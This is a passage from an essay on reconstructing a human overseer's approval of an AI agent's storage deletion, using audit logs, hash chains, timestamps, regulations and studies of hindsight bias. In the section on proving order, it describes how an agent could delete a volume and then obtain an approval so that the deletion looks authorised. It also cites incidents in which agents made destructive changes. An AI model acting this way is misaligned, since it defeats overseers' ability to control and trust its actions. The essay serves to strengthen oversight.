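Snodgrass and colleagues combine these methods. Each time the database saves a set of changes, it hashes the changed rows with their recorded time and links the result to the previous hash. Once a day, it sends the latest hash to an outside notary. A separate program can later reread the whole database, recalculate the hashes and check with the notary whether they match. If the administrator changes the recorded time on 4 March from 14:20 to 14:40, the hashes won't match.

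They tested the design on simulated bank accounts, where it added between 9% and 16% to the running time in most cases and almost nothing when the rows were large. In one experiment, checking the log took less than 1% of the time needed to create it. They ran their own notary for these tests, so the results do not include a commercial service's fees.

Sealing the records at midnight would be too late for the deletion. An administrator who changed the recorded time at 17:00 on 3 March could recalculate every hash since the previous midnight, and the notary would then seal the false version. People often start disputing a damaging action within hours, while the staff involved still have access to everything. Snodgrass and colleagues leave open whether to notarise hourly or daily, but in their tests they did it every five seconds to keep the experiments short. A company could probably seal its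 approval records every few minutes. That would also expose some clock tampering, since an entry dated 14:40 can't contribute to a hash that the notary received at 14:25.

With a daily seal, a mismatch shows only that data from that day has changed. Pavlou and Snodgrass, in *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, developed methods for working out when tampering happened and which data it affected. A software fault can also break a chain, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty.

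Hash functions can become unsafe. Snodgrass and colleagues used one called SHA-1, and researchers have since produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A company that keeps records for many years may need to have them stamped again with a newer function before the old one becomes unreliable.

### What a perfect chain leaves out

A hash chain whose latest hash is held by an outside party shows that nobody has altered the entries since the company handed over that hash, but not that the entries were true. For example, sealing the record at 14:15 on 3 March would have preserved the wrong label.

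It also does not show that the log is complete. A missing link reveals that somebody removed an entry from the middle, but there is no gap if the entry was never written. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another proposal for agent logs, notes that most systems record only actions. If the overseer had refused the deletion, there might have been no entry. The proposal therefore requires a signed record of every decision, including refusals.

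An overseer can also fail to act, so B's draft requires an entry whenever a request or commitment enters a new state. The approval system would write "waiting for the overseer" at 14:15, and if nothing followed, a reviewer could see that the request had stayed open. Without that entry, a request that the overseer ignored would look the same as one that never arrived. The entry still wouldn't show whether the overseer was considering the request or was away.

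### When the clocks disagree

On 3 March, the approval system timestamped the screen and the inventory database timestamped the update. If the two run on different machines, their clocks will differ slightly. According to Adams and colleagues, the times on two timestamp tokens from different clocks establish an order only if the gap between them is greater than the sum of their possible errors.

Suppose each clock can be wrong by up to 15 seconds, so the two can differ by up to 30. The screen and the update are recorded five minutes apart, ten times that, so the screen came first. If they had been recorded ten seconds apart, we couldn't tell the order from the timestamps, because the update could have happened up to 20 seconds before the system built the screen. If it had, the word "scratch" would indicate a fault in the approval software, since the right label was already available to it.

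Better clocks reduce the problem. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. Sharif's format requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, and Sharif suggests comparing an agent's times with those of the outside systems it used. Recording every time in UTC, as Adams and colleagues require, also avoids time-zone errors of an hour or more.

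An authority can also guarantee that all its own tokens can be put in the order it issued them, however inaccurate its clock is. That order may differ from the order of the events if one machine was slow to send its request.

A company can often avoid comparing clocks by having the inventory database number every read and update in a single sequence. If the read for the overseer's screen is number 5,012 and the update is number 5,013, the screen's information came from before the update, regardless of the times the clocks recorded.

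### Proving order without a clock

Reviewers also need to know whether the approval came before the deletion. An agent might delete a volume at 14:29 and obtain an approval at 14:30 that makes the deletion look authorised. B's draft distinguishes two things that records from both sides can show: "correspondence", meaning that the two systems agree about what happened, and "precedence", meaning that one event came before the other. Matching records establish correspondence but don't prove precedence.

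The draft's solution is to make the action depend on something that did not exist before the decision:

1. When the overseer approves the deletion, the approval system creates a random code that nobody could have predicted.
2. The storage service refuses to delete the volume without this code.
3. The service records the code with the deletion and never accepts it again.

If the same code appears in the approval and deletion records, the deletion must have come after the approval, and neither side has to trust the other's clock to establish this. The code must work only once, or a single approval could appear to cover any number of deletions. It also needs an expiry time, because it shows the order of the two events but not how far apart they were. Without one, an agent could use the 3 March approval in May, when the volume might hold different data.

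The method fails if the storage service will also delete volumes without a code. B's draft calls such a system "advisory" and requires records to disclose whether the approval system can block the action. If nothing establishes the order of events, the record must be marked as showing correspondence only. The draft also calls for each record to include the time the system signed it. A signature from 14:30 is evidence of what the overseer decided, but one added when an investigator asks for the file in June shows only what the log contained then.

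The same idea could connect the approval to the screen. If each version of the screen contained its own random code and the "approve" button sent that code back, a reviewer would know that the overseer gave the 14:30 approval using the page from 14:15.

### Two other proposals, and what a draft is worth

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* specifies the fields of each log entry in detail, but the agent produces its own log and signatures are optional. The format has a field for human overrides but no entry type for an ordinary approval. The closest type is "escalation", which has an optional hash of what the agent showed the human. That hash would be the most useful part of the entry for a reviewer of the 3 March approval.

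Each entry has only one time, the time of the event, and these times may never go backwards. If the company kept its inventory changes in this format, the 16:00 correction could not be dated 12:00, because entries already recorded would have later times. The software would have to date the entry 16:00 and put 12:00 in its details. A reviewer could recover both times only if every program did this the same way.

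*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) relies less on the agent. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each produce records, which share a trace number and refer back to earlier events. For the deletion, a reviewer could check the agent's record against the storage service's. An auditing service separate from the agent signs the records and registers them in a transparency log, an append-only log designed to give every reader the same history. Permission changes have their own type of record, so a reviewer could work out what the agent was allowed to do at 14:30.

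Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The design is also general and leaves the exact formats to later documents. Sharif's proposal is more specific, but B's is the only one of the three that explains in detail how to prove that a decision came before an action.

All three are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and none is a standard. The Task Force develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each version of a draft is valid for at most six months. Sharif's March version expired on 29 September 2026 and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's May version on 19 November, while B's August version runs until 14 February 2027. A company can borrow good ideas from these drafts, but if it claims that its logs "comply" with one, it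 is claiming only that it followed a proposal.

### Which times the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

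These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* notes. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026. The wording of the three articles has not changed. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

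An agent that tidies up a company's storage probably isn't high-risk, so the Act might not require any log of the 3 March deletion. Even where the Act applies, logs from 3 March could be deleted after six months, in early September, while the EU's product liability rules give an injured person three years to sue. The Omnibus lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain the data it needs to check compliance, but such an order can't recover logs they have already deleted.

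Some older US rules are more explicit about time. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brokers and dealers may either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record.

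A similar Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR Part 11, requires electronic records to have secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when operators created, changed or deleted a record. New entries must not obscure old ones. Snodgrass and colleagues use this rule as an example, with a table of the drugs patients received in a trial.

The PCAOB's AS 1215 governs auditors' own working papers. Once the deadline for completing an audit file has passed, auditors may add documents but not remove any. Each addition must state who prepared it, when it was added and why. A company could sensibly apply this rule to its approval files. If the overseer writes an explanation on 10 March, a reviewer should be able to see that it was not in the file on 3 March.

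| Rule | Does it require recorded time? | Does it require valid time? | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Not explicitly | Only the start and end of each use, for remote biometric identification | Six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | Yes, for every creation, change and deletion | No | Three or six years for most records |
| FDA 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, for operators' entries and actions | No | As long as the record itself |
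| PCAOB AS 1215 | Yes, as a date, for late additions | Only the dates when auditors finished and reviewed their work | Seven years |

None of these rules requires a company to store valid time for the facts that a record describes. A company could satisfy the SEC or FDA requirement with a rollback table, which keeps only recorded time. For 3 March, that would be enough to establish what a refresh would have shown, but not how late the staff were in recording the move. To measure that delay, the company would also have to store valid time.

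### Permanent records and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The inventory's label "customer data" contains no names, but the overseer's screen might have included a list of files named after customers. The approval record also identifies the overseer. Append-only storage and hash chains make it hard to erase this personal data.

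The AI Act doesn't override that right. As amended, it leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the GDPR has its own exceptions, including for data a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend legal claims. Once a dispute over the deletion looks likely, the company should suspend routine deletion of the relevant records and note its reasons. It can't use the legal claims exception to keep every approval screen indefinitely in case somebody sues.

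Leaving personal data out from the start causes the fewest problems. The log can identify the overseer by a code, as Sharif recommends, with the name in a separate file. The screen can show "40 files named after customers" instead of listing them, if the overseer doesn't need the names to decide.

Where the names do matter, Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash in the permanent log and keeping the content elsewhere, so the company can erase the content without breaking the chain. Erasing it doesn't always remove the personal data, because someone with a list of possible customers could hash each name and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the content before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company erases the string too. The log would still show that an interaction took place and when.

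Sharif's format replaces an erased entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's number and time, gives the reason for the deletion and stores the original hash. Without that stored hash, the next entry would no longer match. But an administrator could erase an embarrassing entry, label the deletion a privacy request, and leave a chain that still passes the check. The original hash also doesn't protect the tombstone's own text, so the stated time and reason could be false. It would be safer to record each erasure as a new entry in the chain, with the name of the person who approved it and a reference to the request.

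Write-once disks and old backups may not allow deletion, so the company can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. The entries and their hashes stay in place, but nobody can read the encrypted data unless a copy of the key survives or the encryption later fails. Because the encrypted data still exists, a data protection authority might not always accept this as erasure.

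All these compromises lose some evidence. If the company erases the whole 14:15 screen, the remaining hash can confirm a copy someone else kept, but can't restore the word "scratch". Storing the label, the time and the customers' names separately would let the company erase the names and keep what a reviewer needs to judge the approval.

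## Carrying out the reconstruction and reporting its gaps

Suppose someone questions the 3 March deletion in June. The company has erased the customers' names from its records but kept the labels and the times. A reviewer can reconstruct the decision in eight steps:

1. Fix the decision and its time.
2. Run the as-of query for that time.
3. Narrow the result to what reached the overseer.
4. Add what was within the overseer's reach.
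5. Restore the rules and authority in force.
6. Check whether there was time to intervene.
7. Mark each item as established, contradicted or not recoverable.
8. Write the finding.

### From the click to the screen

Several decisions contributed to the loss, including the staff's failure to update the inventory at noon and the designers' choice to let a screen show outdated information. The reviewer picks one, here the overseer's approval at 14:30, and notes which record the time comes from. A failure to act has no timestamp, so the reviewer uses the period in which acting would have made a difference. If the approval system deleted volumes automatically after half an hour without an objection, that period would have run from 14:15 to 14:45.

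With both times set to 14:30, the as-of query returns "customer data". The reviewer also runs the query with the recorded time set to today, which shows that the data arrived at 12:00. This result goes on a separate list of facts that were true but not yet on file. Saving each query with its result lets someone else repeat the work.

The third step removes most of what the query returned. The display record contains the word "scratch", which the system read from the inventory at 14:15, but nothing about customer data, so the reviewer takes "customer data" off the list of what reached the overseer. The reviewer also adds to that list any emails, alerts and chat messages to the overseer that arrived by 14:30.

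The label "Customer data" may return in the fourth step. Suppose the March version of the screen had a refresh button but didn't show how old its data was, and the overseer had no access to the agent's trace. A refresh after 14:20 would have shown the new label, so the overseer could have seen it. The overseer could not have seen a file listing in the agent's trace, even if it contained customers' names. The reviewer now has one list to start from when judging actual knowledge and another for constructive knowledge.

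### Rules and authority in force

Companies often tighten their rules after an accident. Suppose that on 3 March the company let overseers approve a deletion without refreshing the screen. On 12 March it starts to require a refresh, and someone enters the new rule with a start date of 1 March so that it covers the whole month. The rule table now has three rows:

| Rule | Valid time | Recorded time |
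|---|---|---|
| No refresh needed | [1 January, ∞) | [1 January, 12 March) |
| No refresh needed | [1 January, 1 March) | [12 March, ∞) |
| Refresh needed | [1 March, ∞) | [12 March, ∞) |

A query for a valid time of 14:30 on 3 March returns "no refresh needed" if the recorded time is also 14:30 on 3 March, and "refresh needed" if the recorded time is today. A table that kept only valid time would have just the last two rows, so the overseer would appear to have broken a rule that was written only after the decision.

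Selecting rules by recorded time alone can also give the wrong result. If the company had announced the refresh rule on 20 February with effect from 1 April, the newest rule on file at 14:30 would have required a refresh, although it did not apply yet. Rules therefore need both times, just as facts do.

Brown (2026) describes Quipu, a database that works this way. Quipu stores facts that AI agents write and keeps both times for its rules as well as its data. Before accepting a change, it checks what the data would look like afterwards and saves a signed verdict. Brown argues that a database with only the latest rules can reproduce what people knew at a given time but not what the rules required of them then.

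Brown tested this in a scripted run in which ordinary programs, not language models, wrote the data. Partway through, the script amended a rule about labels. The software later replayed all 56 decisions it had recorded, 50 approvals and 6 refusals. All 50 approvals were approved again under the old rule and the data of the time. All 50 would have failed under the amended rule, so a reviewer with only the current rules would have wrongly reported them as mistakes.

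Brown wrote both the decisions and the amendment, so the run shows that the software works but does not measure how often a rule change would mislead a real reviewer. The run also compares keeping old rules with keeping only the latest, which is a simpler problem than handling a backdated rule.

The refusals were harder to check because Quipu undoes a refused change and keeps only the verdict. The replay could confirm which rules were in force for all six refusals, but it could not apply those rules again without the refused data. Brown points out that the program requesting the change can keep its own copy. Similarly, a company that wants to find out in June whether an overseer was right to refuse a deletion in March needs a record of the request as well as the verdict.

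The official rules may also differ from the ones the software applied. Brown ran Quipu's audit on five real decisions by a program that checks proposed code edits, and found that the program had been enforcing a limit that was in its local settings but not in the official rules. A company that keeps old versions of its policies but not of its settings could miss such a difference.

Records of the overseer's authority also need both the time a change took effect and the time it was recorded. If a manager withdrew the overseer's authority at 14:00 on 3 March and nobody recorded this until 15:00, an approval at 14:30 was invalid, but the company's list of approvers still included the overseer. The reviewer can report the approval as invalid without assuming that the overseer knew about the withdrawal.

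The reviewer also checks delegated authority. In Quipu, someone acting on delegated authority has only the powers that everyone in the delegation chain had. If a manager who may approve deletions on test and billing systems delegates authority over test and archive systems, the overseer can approve deletions only on test systems. The reviewer works out this overlap from the grants in force at 14:30. Suppose the overlap covered the volume.

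### Time to intervene

Janssen uses four questions to explain what a record must contain. One is "Was a human able to intervene?", and the answer can be no even for an overseer with full authority, if the action finishes before they can respond. All four are yes-or-no questions about whether an event of a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. According to Janssen, a record can be used to answer such a question only if it contains both the category and the relation.

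Another of the four questions shows why the record needs both categories and relations. One agent reads files in a deal room, where a company keeps confidential information about a transaction, and a second agent sends a message to a trading desk. Each action is allowed on its own, but information from the deal room must not reach the traders. The record has to identify the files as confidential and the desk as a forbidden destination (the categories), and show whether the message drew on the files (the relation). A reader with only the relation would see that text moved from one place to another, but not that the move was forbidden, while a reader with only the categories would see two permitted actions.

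To show whether the overseer could have intervened, the record of 3 March has to identify the request as one they could refuse, and connect it to their authority and the time available. The request was open from 14:15 and the deletion could not start without the overseer's click, so they had 15 minutes to refuse. During the last ten, a refresh would have given them a reason to. By contrast, the whole deletion in the PocketOS incident took nine seconds, so even someone with full authority who was watching the log would have had almost no chance to stop it.

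Whether 15 minutes was enough also depends on the overseer's workload. With 40 requests waiting, they would have had about 22 seconds for each. The company should therefore record how many requests were in the queue.

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can contain the category and the relation and still be false. The criterion also covers only findings of fact. The reviewer can use it to check whether the records show that the overseer had time to refresh the screen, but not to decide whether a reasonable person would have done so, because that is a judgement.

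The criterion is open to doubt because experts may not need the category spelled out. A reviewer who knows the company, for example, may recognise a deal room without a label. Janssen plans to test this by giving three expert panels the same cases. One would get only a log of actions, another would also get links showing where information came from, and the third would get both the links and the legal categories. If the panel with only the log answered the questions about relations as well as the third panel did, Janssen would consider the criterion false or trivial. The July 2026 version of the report has no results from the experiment.

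### How much the records can support

An item is established if the surviving records show that it was true, contradicted if they show that it was false, and not recoverable if they leave both possibilities open. An empty log contradicts a claim only if the claimed event would have left an entry in it.

When Brown ran a separate checking program on Quipu's 56 decisions, the program reported 168 discrepancies, none of which concerned a verdict. Quipu had recorded only the rules relevant to each decision, while the checker required an entry for every rule. The checker accepted the records once Brown added entries for the rules that did not apply. Without such entries, a reader can't tell whether a missing rule was irrelevant or the software failed to check it.

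To help reviewers find gaps, Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, divides the evidence for a decision into eight properties. The right-hand column below applies them to the deletion:

| Property | What the reviewer asks | Evidence for 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who acted? | The agent's and overseer's account records |
| Principal authority | On whose behalf, and with whose permission? | The list of approvers at 14:30 |
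| Action boundary | What did the agent request, and what happened? | The request and the storage service's log |
| Policy basis | Which rule applied? | The rule table as of 14:30 |
| Decision basis | What information supported the decision? | The display record |
| Data and resource touch | What did the action read or change? | The volume's identifier |
| Lifecycle context | Which versions of the model, prompts and tools were in use? | The version history |
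| Verification strength | How well can anyone check the record? | Hashes and outside timestamps |

Under the model, whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question and the property, so the same log can be enough for one question and useless for another. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that having a trace or a ledger means having the answer. In three public incidents from 2025 and 2026, involving Replit, Cursor and Claude Code, the records document what the agent did, but no single record shows under what authority it made the destructive change.

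The model also has categories for why a gap exists, and a reviewer can note the category beside "not recoverable". In the first, a permission is missing from the log but might be recorded in another system. In the second, the log's format has no field for permissions, so searching more logs of the same kind won't help. In the third, two records name different approvers, and more evidence might resolve the conflict.

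Calling the records sufficient when a needed fact cannot be recovered from them is an overclaim. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, measured how often simple methods make this mistake. The benchmark has 64 invented cases covering eight types of record and eight conditions. In one condition the records are intact, and in the other seven Solozobov damaged them in a different way:

- removing the evidence of delegated authority
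- removing the policy
- removing details of the versions in use
- making the recorded identities conflict
- breaking some of the links between records
- keeping only the final action
- keeping only documents written afterwards

With eight cases in each condition, only the eight intact cases had sufficient evidence. Each method in the table had to decide which cases those were:

| Method for calling the evidence sufficient | Cases it called sufficient | Of these, wrong | Overclaims as a share of all 64 |
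|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes the checks for its own type | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Each of the eight properties is sufficient | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The ledger method looks better than the trace method mainly because it classified fewer cases as sufficient. Four out of five of those classifications were wrong. The method failed in every case where Solozobov had removed the policy or the evidence of delegated authority, because the ledger entry was still there.

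The property-level method never overclaimed, but neither did two of the simpler ones. Its advantage is that it also identifies which properties are missing, though it did this poorly. It was right about 288 of the 512 properties (56.25%). Solozobov scores each property as sufficient or not, so tossing a coin would get about half right. Accuracy was only 25% both on the action boundary and in the cases with conflicting identities. A reviewer could reasonably trust this method's refusal to call a damaged record sufficient, but should check its list of gaps by hand.

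The cases are synthetic, and fixed rules generated the correct answers. The percentages therefore don't show how often companies' records have these gaps or how often auditors miss them.

Brown then applied the benchmark to Quipu's records and got all 512 properties right, with no overclaims. This score is not comparable with Solozobov's 56.25%, because Brown's program could read the full contents of the records, whereas Solozobov's method used a deliberately restricted set of fields. Brown also wrote that program and took the records from Quipu's own scripted run, then damaged them with separately written software. Brown had already improved Quipu after a first attempt exposed two faults, and finding them was arguably more useful than the perfect score. The signature on a verdict had not covered the writer's identity, and a refusal had not kept the requester's identity.

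On the same records, judging completeness by whether a trace was present overclaimed in 87.5% of cases, the worst possible rate. Quipu always produces a trace, so its presence does not indicate whether the contents are complete.

### The finding for 3 March

The reviewer can now mark the items, of which "Decision basis" needs the most care. The 14:20 inventory entry never reached the overseer's screen, so a reviewer who cites it as sufficient evidence for this item would be overclaiming, which is an easy mistake to make.

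| Item | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held customer data at 14:30 | Established | The inventory as corrected at 16:00 |
| The inventory listed customer data at 14:30 | Established | The as-of query |
| The screen listed customer data | Contradicted | The display record |
| The screen displayed its own age | Contradicted | The display record |
| A refresh would have shown customer data | Established | The as-of query and the March version of the screen |
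| The rules required a refresh | Contradicted | The rule table as of 14:30 |
| The overseer had authority to approve | Established | The grants in force at 14:30 |
| The overseer could have refused | Established | The approval system's and storage service's logs |
| The overseer read the word "scratch" | Not recoverable | The log shows only the click |
| The overseer had heard about the move | Not recoverable | No messages mention it, but a conversation would leave no record |

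The finding itself can then be one paragraph:

> At 14:30 on 3 March, the overseer approved the deletion of a volume that had held customer data since 12:00. The overseer's screen showed information from 14:15 and described the volume as "scratch", as the inventory did at that time. The inventory had listed the customer data since 14:20, and refreshing the screen would have shown this. The rules in force did not require a refresh, and the screen did not show how old its information was. The overseer had authority to approve or refuse the request, and the deletion could not start without their approval. The records do not show whether the overseer read the label or had heard from someone else that customer data had been moved to the volume. The reviewer used the correction entered at 16:00 only to establish what was on the volume and when it arrived, and did not apply the refresh rule adopted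 on 12 March.

The finding omits the words "knew" and "should have known". Whoever applies the legal standard can decide whether the overseer knew or should have known, and a reader who disagrees with that conclusion can still use the facts.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

Outsiders can carry out only part of this procedure on a real decision. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. OpenAI's reviewers were judging a person's use of a chatbot rather than an agent's action, but the same questions about what they knew arise.

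Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary writes that, from what OpenAI could see at the time, the company did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. The public explanation does not include the day or hour of the decision.

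The letter dates from 26 February 2026, 16 days after the attack, so its statement about the review has a valid time in June 2025 but a recorded time in February 2026. It also comes from a company that was already facing criticism. A reviewer's note from June 2025 would be much better evidence.

According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described gun violence scenarios over several days in June 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. These details don't show which messages each employee read, or whether some saw only a summary.

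The chat logs would help, but British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December 2026, a US judge ordered that the logs be released on 8 December (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The order allows narrow redactions and withholds conversations about weapons and explosives, some of which may be relevant to whether there was credible planning.

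Even complete logs would show what the user had written by the time of the ban, but not what the reviewers opened. Anyone reconstructing the decision would also have to leave out later evidence. The shooter opened a second account after the ban, so nobody could have read its messages when making the June decision. O'Leary says OpenAI discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public. Whether OpenAI should have found it sooner, given that it already had a system for detecting people who returned after a ban, is a separate question.

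O'Leary describes the threshold for referral as "credible and imminent", but The Standard quotes an OpenAI statement with the words "credible or imminent". A credible plan for some later date would have been enough to justify a referral under the "or" wording, but not under the "and" wording. The protocol's text as it stood in June 2025 should settle which wording applied, and neither quotation is a substitute for it.

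OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary says it would refer the same account under the new protocol. As with Quipu's 50 approvals, a decision that fails the new rule is not evidence that the reviewers misapplied the old one. The old threshold may still have been bad, but that is a criticism of the people who set it and depends on what they knew at the time. O'Leary dates the work on new criteria to "several months" before the letter. If the new rule took effect before the attack, a reviewer could also ask whether anyone considered applying it to accounts that OpenAI had already banned, which would be a separate decision with its own decision time.

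Who made the decision is disputed. Lawsuits filed in April allege that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that OpenAI's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead (Michigan Public, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes further complaints alleging that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played a part. The internal messages from June 2025 might settle the matter, if they survive.

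OpenAI had about eight months between the ban and the attack to contact the police. Whether a referral would have prevented the attack is a separate question. OpenAI wants the lawsuits moved to Canada partly because much of the evidence on causation is there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). That evidence cannot show what OpenAI's reviewers knew.

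A finding based on public evidence would therefore be short. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, people reviewed it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. The reviewers could not have relied on the second account. Public sources do not establish what the reviewers read, exactly which rule they applied or who made the final decision, although OpenAI may have records of all three. A good report would name the missing records so that a court knows what to ask for.

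### What the procedure cannot recover

Other gaps remain even when a reviewer has access to every record. Janssen lists several places where information can pass without leaving a usable trace, including a person carrying it from one screen to another. The following would be out of reach for the 3 March deletion:

- **The overseer's beliefs.** The click is the same whether they trusted the label, doubted it or never read it.
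- **Unrecorded conversations.** Only the people who were there can report a warning given over lunch.
- **Details lost in a summary.** If nobody kept the material that the agent summarised, a reviewer cannot tell what the agent left out.
- **What happened inside a model or an outside tool.** A stored answer, such as a vendor's reply that a volume is "safe to delete", does not show how the system reached it.
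- **Unwritten practice.** The rules might have allowed overseers to take their time while managers expected an answer within a minute. The rule table contains only the official version.
- **What would have happened otherwise.** The inventory shows what a refresh would have displayed, but not whether the overseer would have noticed the new label and refused.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, and they work best soon after the decision, before people have compared their accounts. By June, both the overseer and the interviewer know that the customer data is gone, which can influence the questions and the answers.

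## Judging the decision without being swayed by the outcome

Whoever judges the overseer in June has the same problem as the interviewer. The finding for 3 March may be accurate in every detail and still lead to an unfair verdict, because the reader learns from its first sentence that the volume held customer data. The reader must then judge how risky the approval looked at 14:30 while already knowing the outcome. Psychologists have studied this task since the 1970s, and people are bad at it even when they try to be fair.

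### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem to have been more likely than it was, which leads a reviewer to think the overseer should have seen the danger coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. It can affect even a reviewer who knows exactly how likely the bad outcome was, so they may accept that the danger was tiny and still think less of the overseer.

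*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiment on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group did not know the ending. Four other groups each read that a different ending had happened, which was true for only one group. On average, students who had not been given an ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the group that had read an ending rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

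Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a sentence saying that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff then tested whether people can set this knowledge aside. They overestimated what they would have known without it. They also overestimated what other people had known, which is close to what a reviewer has to estimate.

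To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey gave students all the relevant information that the decision-maker had (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the gamble. Students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to +30. The average was 7.5 if they read that he had won and −6.5 if they read that he had got nothing, although the odds were the same. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes a medical case from the same research. A surgeon performed a heart bypass that kills 8% of patients, and people rated the decision to operate more favourably if the patient survived.

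The first of Baron and Hershey's five studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 people online. Ratings of successful and failed decisions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. It appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias may affect different stages of a disciplinary case. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, told people about a farmer who houses her workers near a river and spends the flood-protection budget on their kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, so they considered the farmer more negligent and blamed her more. They also wanted a heavier punishment,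 but perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of the difference in punishment. If company reviewers are similar, hindsight bias will matter most when they decide whether the overseer was at fault, and outcome bias when they choose the penalty.

### The drawbridge experiment

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias on a negligence case with explicit costs. They showed 76 Stanford students a slide show with a half-hour soundtrack about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed an operator in the months when boats used the river, and had to decide whether to pay for one in winter too. Without an operator to raise the bridge, ice or debris could get stuck under it and cause a flood.

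A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Under Judge Hand's formula, hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. Two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats broke loose in winter.

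Twenty-five of the students saw a planning hearing and had to decide whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 saw a trial with almost the same testimony. In the trial, the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge during the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told the trial group to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

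Nineteen of the 25 planners (76%) would not have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (56.9%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

About half of the jurors also heard a warning about hindsight. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways in which events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. The warning made no significant difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not. With about 25 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

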